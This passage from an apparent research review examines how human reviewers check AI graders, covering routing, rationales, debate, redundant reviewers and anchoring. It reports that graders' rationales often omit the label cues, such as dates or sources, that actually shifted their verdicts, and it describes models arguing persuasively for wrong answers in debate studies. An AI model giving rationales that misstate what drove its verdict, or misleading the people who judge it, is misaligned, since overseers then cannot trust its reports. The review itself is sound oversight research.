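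Routing can work only if the grader is less confident when it is wrong, and two later studies led by Rishub Jain found that it often is not. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, which limited the possible gain from any routing rule. On three tests of deception detection, the model's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its answer was right.

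Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger potential gain from combining human and AI judgments, but no reliable way to achieve it. They collected judgments from 416 people and two AI models on 3,957 items, which included tests of whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three unaided people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on another 15.5%.

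A perfect router would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. In practice, Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best routing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

### Rationales in other experiments from 2026

People might rely less on a wrong answer if they also saw alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw two suggested answers with explanations tended to choose the first, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues therefore showed people a model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and hid the model's confidence.

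Showing the rationales did not prevent over-reliance. Groups of three were 7.3 points more accurate than unaided groups on the items Sonnet answered correctly, but on the items it answered wrongly, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The two effects almost canceled out because Sonnet was right about two-thirds of the time. Overall accuracy changed only from 62.5% to 61.7%, so it did not reveal the harm on the items Sonnet got wrong.

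In the test of whether a model was lying, the model's top answer was sometimes wrong while another listed answer was right. Among people who chose a listed answer in those cases, only 11% chose the right one. Accuracy also fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed plans that were unsafe, which are the ones a safety review most needs to catch.

No group saw the three answers without rationales, so the study does not show how much the rationales contributed. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational. They also classified items as right or wrong using a separate set of Sonnet's answers, which did not always match the suggestions people saw. On factual questions, for example, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it produced the suggestions.

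In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts and explain which law each post broke. Some people saw one suggested legal category with a short rationale, some saw arguments for and against several categories, and others had no help. The single suggestion made people faster when it was right. It did not improve their explanations and sometimes made them worse. Evaluators who ask reviewers to justify their labels should therefore not expect the grader's rationale to improve those justifications.

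*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations helped people both accept a model's correct answers and recover from its mistakes. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts raised them less, to 68.3% and 36.2%.

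The model was wrong about as often in this experiment as in the DeepMind one, so its error rate does not explain the different results, but the type of question might. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text on the screen. The DeepMind participants had to judge facts about the world, and to check the model's reasoning they would have had to open and assess the sources it depended on.

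If this is the reason, a rationale should help when the reviewer can check it against the item. For example, a reviewer could check a rationale that quotes the command an agent ran, but would need to know chemistry to check one that says a chemical synthesis is unworkable.

The experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) most resembles the review of a grader. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, first without seeing the grader's output. They then saw the grader's score and rationale for each criterion, rated how far they agreed with it, and could change their own score. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who decided on the correct scores had read the grader's comments, so part of this improvement may be circular.

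The researchers replaced some of the grader's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original, and 26 of these seeded errors were usable. Reviewers did not know about them, although the instructions told them that the grader could be wrong. They tended to agree less with the seeded errors than with sound scores. For a randomly chosen seeded error and sound score, there is about a 77% chance that the reviewer agreed less with the seeded error, compared with 50% for guessing.

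This shows that experienced people can remain critical when they see a rationale. The experiment probably overstates how well they would detect a grader's own mistakes, since an error of two points on a five-point scale is large. If the rationale beside an altered score still supported the original score, the mismatch would also have revealed the error. Dong and colleagues did not include a group that saw scores without rationales, so the experiment cannot show whether the rationales made people more or less critical.

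### Does a rationale report what produced the verdict?

Evaluators also read rationales to learn what a grader responds to. If a grader favors answers from a famous source, evaluators may hope its rationale will mention the source. This works only if the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reports the considerations that produced the verdict.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested faithfulness by changing a label while leaving the text alone. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. The researchers labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. They then swapped the labels, replaced them with an uninformative badge, or removed them.

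The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations written with and without labels. This figure is hard to interpret. They calculate the distance as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, where cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, from −1 to 1. A distance of 0.75 would require a similarity of −0.5, which is implausibly low for two explanations of the same comparison. Any change to a prompt can also alter a model's wording without altering its reasons.

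A more informative measure is whether the explanations echoed the labels, scored from 0 to 1. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama scored 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three models scored 0.10 or less. This suggests that some graders adapt their reasons to a label and others mostly do not.

The researchers also tried to make the graders more faithful. In their procedure, the grader first writes notes on each of four criteria, with supporting quotations and no verdict. It cannot change these notes later and must base its scores and verdict on them. The researchers tested this by showing graders swapped labels and then revealing the true ones. Ordinary graders changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for graders that used locked notes. Only telling the grader to consider the four criteria, a common instruction in rubrics, made almost no difference.

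Ties may explain part of the improvement. In comparisons without labels, graders with locked notes called the summaries equal 82% to 94% of the time, while ordinary graders almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the result may not hold for summaries that differ in quality.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly larger models, including GPT-4o. The graders chose between two answers to a factual question or two pieces of creative writing. The researchers added invented labels to the texts, such as the year of writing or the author's education, then swapped them. On average, the swap changed how often a grader preferred the first text by 18 percentage points for factual answers and 23 for creative writing. The graders' rationales mentioned the label in only 10% of cases for factual answers and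 2% for creative writing.

For example, when one factual answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points, but none of its rationales mentioned the dates. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which used the same measures, also found that verdicts changed with source and date labels that the rationales never mentioned.

Qwen3-235B showed the opposite mismatch. It mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, but swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. An evaluator who looked for bias in the rationales would have suspected Qwen of an ethnicity bias that it barely showed and missed GPT-4o's preference for recent answers.

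The format of the answers partly explains these results. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a choice and then a brief reason, and the ordinary graders in *Faithful or Fabricated?* also gave the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have produced it. The prompt also named correctness and clarity as the criteria, which gave the graders a reason not to mention anything else.

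Most current graders are newer than these models and can reason at length before they answer. Their reasoning can therefore affect the verdict, but it may still be incomplete. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models also often followed a hint without mentioning it.

Real graders encounter similar cues. CAISI's graders, for example, receive the original score of the run they are reviewing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that graders move toward earlier scores they can see, even when told to disregard them. Graders do not follow every cue, however, and often ignore a wrong reference answer.

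An unfaithful rationale can still contain a good argument. If the grader cites an agent's edit to the test file, and the transcript shows that edit, the verdict is sound whatever caused the grader to reach it. The danger is greater in close comparisons, such as a choice between two good essays. A grader that picks one essay because of its label can list that essay's real strengths, and a reviewer can confirm every one of them without discovering the bias. To find it, an evaluator has to change the label and check whether the verdict changes, as in these experiments.

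Rationales can also help evaluators find mistakes without influencing reviewers. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined labels that language models had given to classroom conversations. Correct labels tended to come with short explanations that pointed to something observable in the conversation, while wrong ones more often came with hedging, extra words and remarks about the model's own thinking. A program can use these patterns to choose which items people should check, and the evaluator can then hide the rationales from reviewers.

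## Do arguments for both sides help reviewers catch a wrong verdict?

A rationale gives the reviewer the case for only one verdict. If a grader has failed an essay, the reviewer reads about its faults and may never consider why it might deserve to pass. A possible remedy is to show the reviewer the rationale alongside a model's best case for the opposite verdict.

There are two reasons to expect arguments for both sides to help. Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that people show less confirmation bias when they explicitly consider the opposite possibility. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

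### Who chooses the side?

Experiments on debate usually compare it with a single adviser, a model or person that argues for one of two answers. In most of them, the researchers choose the adviser's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this setup "consultancy" in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They distinguish it from "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would give if asked directly.

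Open consultancy is the closest match to reviewing a grader, because a grader also chooses its own verdict, gives reasons for it and is usually right. When an adviser is assigned a side at random, always believing it gives 50% accuracy, so ignoring it doesn't lower accuracy on average. But if a grader is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who always believes it is also right 90% of the time, and overruling it risks rejecting a verdict that is probably correct.

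The mistakes also fall on different questions. An adviser whose answer is assigned at random defends wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike, while a grader's mistakes tend to be on hard ones. In a study by Kenton and colleagues that used language models in place of human judges, the judges did worse when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it, probably because the questions were harder.

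### A model that was right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues studied an open adviser in an experiment preliminary to the one with 20 minutes of web research. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

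Participants first gave their own answer and a probability. Half then read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. Next, everyone questioned GPT-3.5 freely and gave a final answer and probability. They spent about seven minutes on each question and had no other sources to check.

| | Saw arguments for both answers | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Average move toward the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
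| Final accuracy (the model alone: 75%) | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .376 | .329 |

Without the two arguments, the move of 1.60 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 5, so someone who began undecided would end up 83% sure of the model's answer. With the arguments, the move of 1.07 multiplies the odds by about 2.9, and the same person would end up 74% sure. The model was right 75% of the time, so 74% is close to the confidence its record alone would justify.

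The difference in movement appeared in the preregistered statistical models and in an exploratory test, although it was not one of the study's eight hypotheses. The researchers predicted that the arguments would increase overall accuracy, but the data did not support this. The gap between 73% and 69% could easily be due to chance. Only the people who had not seen the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone, but this is not enough to show that the arguments made the difference.

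The most encouraging result is that, on questions the model got wrong, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than people who had not (p < .001). These questions made up a quarter of the total, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the four-point gap in overall accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 16 points on the questions the model got wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and analyses chosen after seeing the data are more likely to produce false positives, so this result needs a replication.

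The arguments seem to have made people more doubtful in general without making them better at telling when to doubt. The researchers predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved toward right answers and how far they moved toward wrong ones, but found no reliable change in that gap. A general increase in doubt can still correct more wrong answers than it causes. People moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong (0.80, versus 1.51 when it was right), which probably left more of them close to 50%, where a little extra doubt changes the answer.

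People who had seen both arguments were no less accurate, but they had significantly worse Brier scores, which measure the average squared distance between a person's probabilities and the truth. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group had more confidence in a model that was usually right. People who had seen both arguments doubted the model more, which helped when it was wrong but made them needlessly unsure when it was right.

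Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system imitating their questioning strategy became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on their answers or confidence, and nobody earned it.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its responses, or both. A stronger model would contradict itself less often, so this way of catching mistakes may not work on current graders.

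### Debates in front of human judges

The first experiments on debate with human judges, in 2022, used debates of only one or two turns and did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Two later experiments produced larger gains, but under conditions that favored debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a short story they could not read. The debaters could read it and reveal short quotations. When the debaters were people, mostly members of a university debate team, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for a single human adviser arguing a randomly assigned side. With GPT-4 in these roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, and the difference was not significant.

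GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. A grader that reaches a wrong verdict by mistake may be more persuasive than GPT-4 was, like the human advisers, because it does not have to argue against its own conclusion.

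In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of question. They had the model write sixteen versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single randomly assigned adviser and 60% with no help. Their confidence was also better calibrated after debates. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get a wrong adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to reveal.

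A reviewer who can open the agent's transcript does not depend on an opponent in this way. Some of debate's advantage in these two experiments came from the debaters' access to a text the judges could not read, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary review. When Kenton and colleagues gave their model judges the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judges answer alone.

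More recent experiments have used questions on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants' accuracy on factual claims about the disease rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single, randomly assigned adviser.

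Debate also improved the Brier score in this experiment, from .335 with a single adviser to .231, whereas arguments for both sides made it worse in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. The results probably differ because of how often the adviser was wrong. Extra doubt is useful when an adviser is wrong half the time, but much less useful when it is wrong a quarter of the time.

The newest experiment used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a single adviser, again assigned at random, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

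This is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears. The debate group's accuracy started below 50%, so its members could have improved just by giving up a false belief and guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates. With that many people, the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models did not improve significantly, and one small model became much worse. A team that replaces its human reviewers with a model therefore cannot assume that arguments for both sides will help.

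### How often must the grader be wrong for doubt to pay?

Kenton and colleagues compared "open consultancy", which uses a single adviser, with "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer that the model prefers and another opposes it. When the preferred answer was wrong, the judges did much better with debate. When it was right, they did slightly worse. The preferred answer was right for 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task, so the small loss applied to many more questions than the large gain. Overall, debate was no more accurate than consultancy, and for some judges and tasks it was less accurate. The judges were language models from 2024 or earlier, but the overall accuracy of human reviewers also depends on how often the preferred answer is right.

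Take again the grader's error rate e, the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers reverse, d, and the share of right verdicts that they reverse, f. Arguments for both sides will usually raise both d and f. They reduce the total number of errors if

e × (increase in d) > (1 − e) × (increase in f)

The results of Rahman and colleagues provide values for a rough calculation. When we pool their figures for the single-adviser sessions, people gave the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If we treat the adviser's position as a grader's verdict, d is .37 and f is .16. In a debate, people were right 70% of the time without knowing which side a grader would have taken, so d is about .70 and f about .30.

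Debate therefore increases d by about .33 and f by about .14. The two sides of the inequality are equal when e is .14/(.33 + .14), or about 30%. Debate produces fewer total errors than a single adviser only if the grader is wrong more often than that.

| How often the grader is wrong | Accuracy if reviewers accept everything | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with a debate | How much worse a missed error must be for debate to be the better of the two |
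|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 82% | 70% | 8 times |
| 10% | 90% | 79% | 70% | 4 times |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Equally bad |
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% | Less than half as bad |

The last column compares the harm of missing a wrong verdict with the harm of reversing a right one. In a test for dangerous behavior, a missed failure could easily be more than four times as harmful as a false alarm, in which case debate would be worth using even if the grader is wrong only 10% of the time. In a routine comparison of two chatbots, the two mistakes may do about equal harm, in which case the extra doubt would make the results worse.

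Suppose a grader gives 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong. With a single adviser, reviewers would reverse 37 of the wrong verdicts and 145 of the right ones. With a debate, they would reverse 70 wrong verdicts and 269 right ones. In both cases, only about one in five reversals would be justified. Of the verdicts that reviewers accept, 4.5% would be wrong after a debate, compared with 7.7% after advice from a single adviser. The extra reversals would do less harm if each one led to a second check instead of changing the result directly.

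The 30% threshold is only illustrative. Rahman and colleagues chose the adviser's side at random, and people who know that a grader is usually right would probably reverse fewer of its verdicts, both right and wrong. A real grader's mistakes would also be harder to spot than an assigned wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that people judge the debate without knowing the grader's verdict. If they see the verdict first, it may influence how they read the arguments.

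Arguments for both sides do not necessarily make reviewers less accurate on right verdicts. Recchia and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. If f stays the same while d rises, arguments for both sides help at any error rate. However, each participant answered only three questions that the model got right, and even a small loss matters when most verdicts are right. At an error rate of 10%, an increase of two percentage points in f cancels an increase of 18 points in d.

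### Who writes the opposing case?

The opposing argument is most useful when the grader is wrong, but that may also be when a model has the most difficulty writing it. If the grader passed an agent because it overlooked a suspicious command, the same model may overlook that command again when it argues for a fail. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debater on the correct side had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so a grader that believes its mistaken verdict would argue for it more persuasively than for the correct one. A different model might notice evidence that the grader missed, but it could share some of the grader's weaknesses. Even a good opposing argument doesn't help if people ignore it, as Jain and colleagues suspected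 they did in the DeepMind experiment.

Another option is to show the opposing case only to people who seem to trust the model too much, as the system in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. It generates ten answers with explanations, recommends the most common answer, and uses the share of the ten that agree as its confidence. When the user's trust is high, it also shows an explanation for the other answer, if one of the ten supports it. This could spare people some needless doubt about right answers. But if all ten support the same wrong answer, the system has no opposing explanation to show, so the user gets no warning about the model's most confident mistakes.

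## Does adding more reviewers help?

A model that writes the case against a verdict may have the same blind spots as the grader, so a team might prefer to add a second person. Many safety-critical workplaces already do this, such as when two radiologists read the same mammogram or two nurses work out the same dose. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if each person catches 70% of problems and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 91%.

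### What a second person changes

A second person can catch errors the first misses, and can also make the first work harder. In a 1920 experiment that Skitka cites, 93% of people thought of more word associations in company than alone. But company can also distract people, and they often make less effort when a group shares responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 experiment where people watched for brief flashes on a screen, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

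Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of other people strengthens whatever a person already tends to do. If so, adding a second reviewer would make a careful checker more careful, but could make someone who usually accepts the AI's verdict accept it even more readily.

These effects can occur in any shared task. Reviewers of an AI grader have a further problem because they all see the same verdict. If the verdict is a wrong pass, two people who would have made different mistakes without seeing it may both accept it.

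### Students and pilots in pairs

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested pairs in the flight simulation described earlier. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Each crew made four flights with the same kind of aid. In the pairs, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map while working on multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

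Each crew received one of three kinds of training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to check them. A third group learned that they had to check every directive, and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each directive.

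On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Pairs did no better than individuals on either type. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the instruction to verify had an effect.

| Training | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Crews could check directives | 3.84 |
| Crews must check directives | 3.31 |
| Crews must check, and learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

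Only the training about errors made a significant difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. People may remember the training when the aid gives them a directive, but have nothing to remind them of it when the aid does not announce an event. Even the crews with this training followed 43% of the wrong directives.

If each student misses 31% of unannounced events and the misses are unrelated, a pair should miss about 10%, or 0.6 events instead of 1.85. With 48 crews of each kind, the study was probably large enough to detect that difference. A smaller benefit, such as half an error fewer per crew, could easily have gone unnoticed.

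Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published a parallel study of professional pilots in 2001. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in the study's two-person crews too. A second professional did not eliminate the bias, but the study can't show whether one reduced it, because no pilots flew alone for comparison.

Unlike these crews, two people reviewing a grader's output usually work separately. Each goes through the whole item on their own screen and records a label. A co-pilot who noticed a wrong directive had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button, and had arithmetic to do at the same time. Separate reviewers should therefore be more likely to catch different errors.

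### Separate screens, shared responsibility

Separate screens do not prevent social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people supervise a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. An automated system diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening two readings. Half the participants believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result counted.

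People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with 85 for people who believed they had a partner. In the pairs, at least one person fully checked an average of 125, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses, chosen independently, would have covered about 137.

That experiment measured how much people checked the automated system but not how well they detected its mistakes, because the system made none. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that included failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, which canceled out the advantage of having two of them. When people expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked as much as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. A team whose software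 records only the final agreed label cannot give that feedback, so it may lose much of the benefit of adding reviewers.

### When the second reviewer sees the first one's decision

In some teams, a senior reviewer checks a junior reviewer's labels. Cymek studied this arrangement by having people look for a letter E hidden in the visual noise of mammogram-like images. About one image in ten contained an E.

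When second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, neither group reduced its effort. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two unrelated solo inspectors.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a partner but were placed by a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three-quarters of the images and none after that. These inspectors averaged 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 8.9 for first inspectors. Of the nine unmarked targets in the last quarter, they found an average of 3.05, compared with 3.21 for people working alone and 4.00 for first inspectors. The differences in targets found could be due to chance.

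This is mildly reassuring, but the script never marked a wrong place, so the second inspectors could not have made a commission error. Seeing a colleague's work did more harm in earlier research that Cymek reviews, where people spent less time on a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable colleague had checked it first, but not if a less reliable one had.

Each added reviewer who can see the grader's verdicts is another person inspecting after a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot that marked about 95% of the defects correctly. The robot missed five defects near the end. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups took their time and searched almost the entire surface of the boards, so a record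 of what they looked at would not have revealed the difference.

### Three reviewers and one verdict

Suppose three reviewers each miss half of a grader's wrong verdicts. If their misses are unrelated, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of those verdicts get past all three, and at least one reviewer catches the other 87.5%.

Now suppose that 40% of the wrong verdicts look so convincing that everyone accepts them. Each reviewer still misses 50 out of every 100, but 40 of those are now the same for everyone. That leaves 10 misses among the other 60 verdicts, or one in six. If these remaining misses are unrelated, the share that at least one reviewer catches is

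.60 × (1 − (1/6)³) = .597

| Number of reviewers | Caught if misses are unrelated | Caught if all miss the same 20% | Caught if all miss the same 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 58% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% | 60% |

When everyone misses the same 40% of errors, the third reviewer adds less than two percentage points, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 60%. An evaluator can test whether reviewers miss the same errors by giving them all the same set of seeded errors. If each of three reviewers misses half of 100 seeded errors and their misses are independent, about 12 or 13 errors should be missed by all three. If all three miss the same 40, adding a fourth reviewer will help little.

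These figures assume that the team acts whenever any reviewer objects, a rule that also increases false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 2% of correct verdicts, at least one will object to almost 6% of them.

A majority vote produces fewer false alarms but does not necessarily catch more errors. If three reviewers independently catch half of the wrong verdicts each, the majority also catches half. If each catches less than half, the majority catches fewer than a single reviewer would. Majority votes raised accuracy in the DeepMind experiment, where unaided people rejected 61.5% of the model's wrong verdicts. A majority of three such people, voting independently, would reject about 67%. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdict rejected about 45%, and a majority of three of them, also voting independently, would reject only 43%.

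### When agreement stops being a sign of accuracy

Showing reviewers the same AI verdict also makes them agree more with each other. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, five unaided annotators unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When the form already highlighted GPT-4's labels, the figure was 38%.

Research teams often report agreement between annotators as evidence that their labels are reliable. If several people independently choose the same label, they probably all saw something in the text that supports it. But if a model showed them all the same suggestion, they may agree only because they followed it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agreement is then a good sign only if the model's interpretation is more correct than people's own.

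Correcting for chance does not solve this. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose a grader passes half of the items, and two reviewers don't read any of them. Each copies the verdict 80% of the time and otherwise flips a coin. Both copy the verdict on 64% of items, and they agree on half of the remaining 36%, so they agree on 82% overall. Chance predicts 50%, so

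kappa = (.82 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .64

Many teams would consider this respectable, although neither reviewer has judged anything.

Unanimous approval from several reviewers can be only slightly more reliable than approval from one. In the earlier example, the grader got 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. If reviewers never reverse a right verdict and one reviewer misses half of the wrong ones, 5.3% of the verdicts that reviewer accepts are wrong. With three such reviewers whose misses are unrelated, only 1.4% of the verdicts they all accept are wrong. But if all three miss the same 40 wrong verdicts, the figure is 4.3%.

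### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

Discussion might help if one group member notices an error and convinces the others. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with 326 online workers, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Some people decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until their group agreed.

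Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction. Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied less on the tool, but this did not make them more accurate either.

Judging by the chat logs, the tool gained influence because some people took its prediction as the starting point for their own opinion, and groups sometimes used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. Two reviewers who disagree about a grader's verdict could easily use that verdict as a tiebreaker too, even though they are supposed to be checking it.

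Several AI opinions can put more pressure on people than one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three AI systems changed their answers more often when the three agreed than when they were split. A split made people less likely to follow the majority, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Agreement between graders is useful evidence if they tend to make different mistakes, but if they share their mistakes, showing reviewers that all the graders agreed would make the reviewers overconfident.

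### A second person who works independently

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge an item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of unaided people. They then compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

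The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The AI was right 77% of the time. Most of the gain came from avoiding people's reluctance to change their minds. When people initially disagreed with a correct AI answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person with no earlier answer to defend reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

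When the AI was wrong, the independent procedure did about 12 points worse than AI advice. People who had disagreed with a wrong answer before seeing it rejected it 80% of the time afterward, while the second person rejected it only 47% of the time. Items that misled the AI also often misled people who had not seen its answer. Hiding the AI's answer therefore removes one cause of shared mistakes, but difficult items can still cause them.

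For a team that reviews a grader, the choice between the procedure and advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The procedure was about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right. If the same differences applied to a grader with 100 wrong verdicts in 1,000, the procedure would keep about 94 more right verdicts and catch about 12 fewer wrong ones. It would be the worse choice if missing a wrong verdict did more than eight times as much harm as reversing a right one.

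The procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and the AI. Berger and colleagues give a formula for its accuracy when all the judgments are independent. If h is the accuracy of each person and g that of the grader, it is

hg + h²(1 − g) + h(1 − h)g

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the grader are both right, where the first person is right, the grader is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and where the grader is right, the first person is wrong and the second person agrees with the grader. If each person is right 70% of the time and the grader is right 90% of the time, the final verdict is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than accepting every verdict from the grader. Both people have to reject a verdict to overturn it, so out of 1,000 verdicts they correct 49 of the 100 wrong ones but overturn 81 of the 900 right ones.

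The second person's skill also matters. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, results were 6 to 17 points better than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, depending on the first person's skill. They were 1 to 3 points worse when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. The second person was needed in only 22% to 49% of cases, so a team could reserve its best reviewers for this job.

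### Can a second model be the independent check?

A second model costs less than a second person and can check every item. But if its prompt includes the first grader's verdict, that verdict can influence it too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score below 4, which the researchers had chosen at random. The texts were the same under both kinds of prompt, so an independent grader should have given them the same scores.

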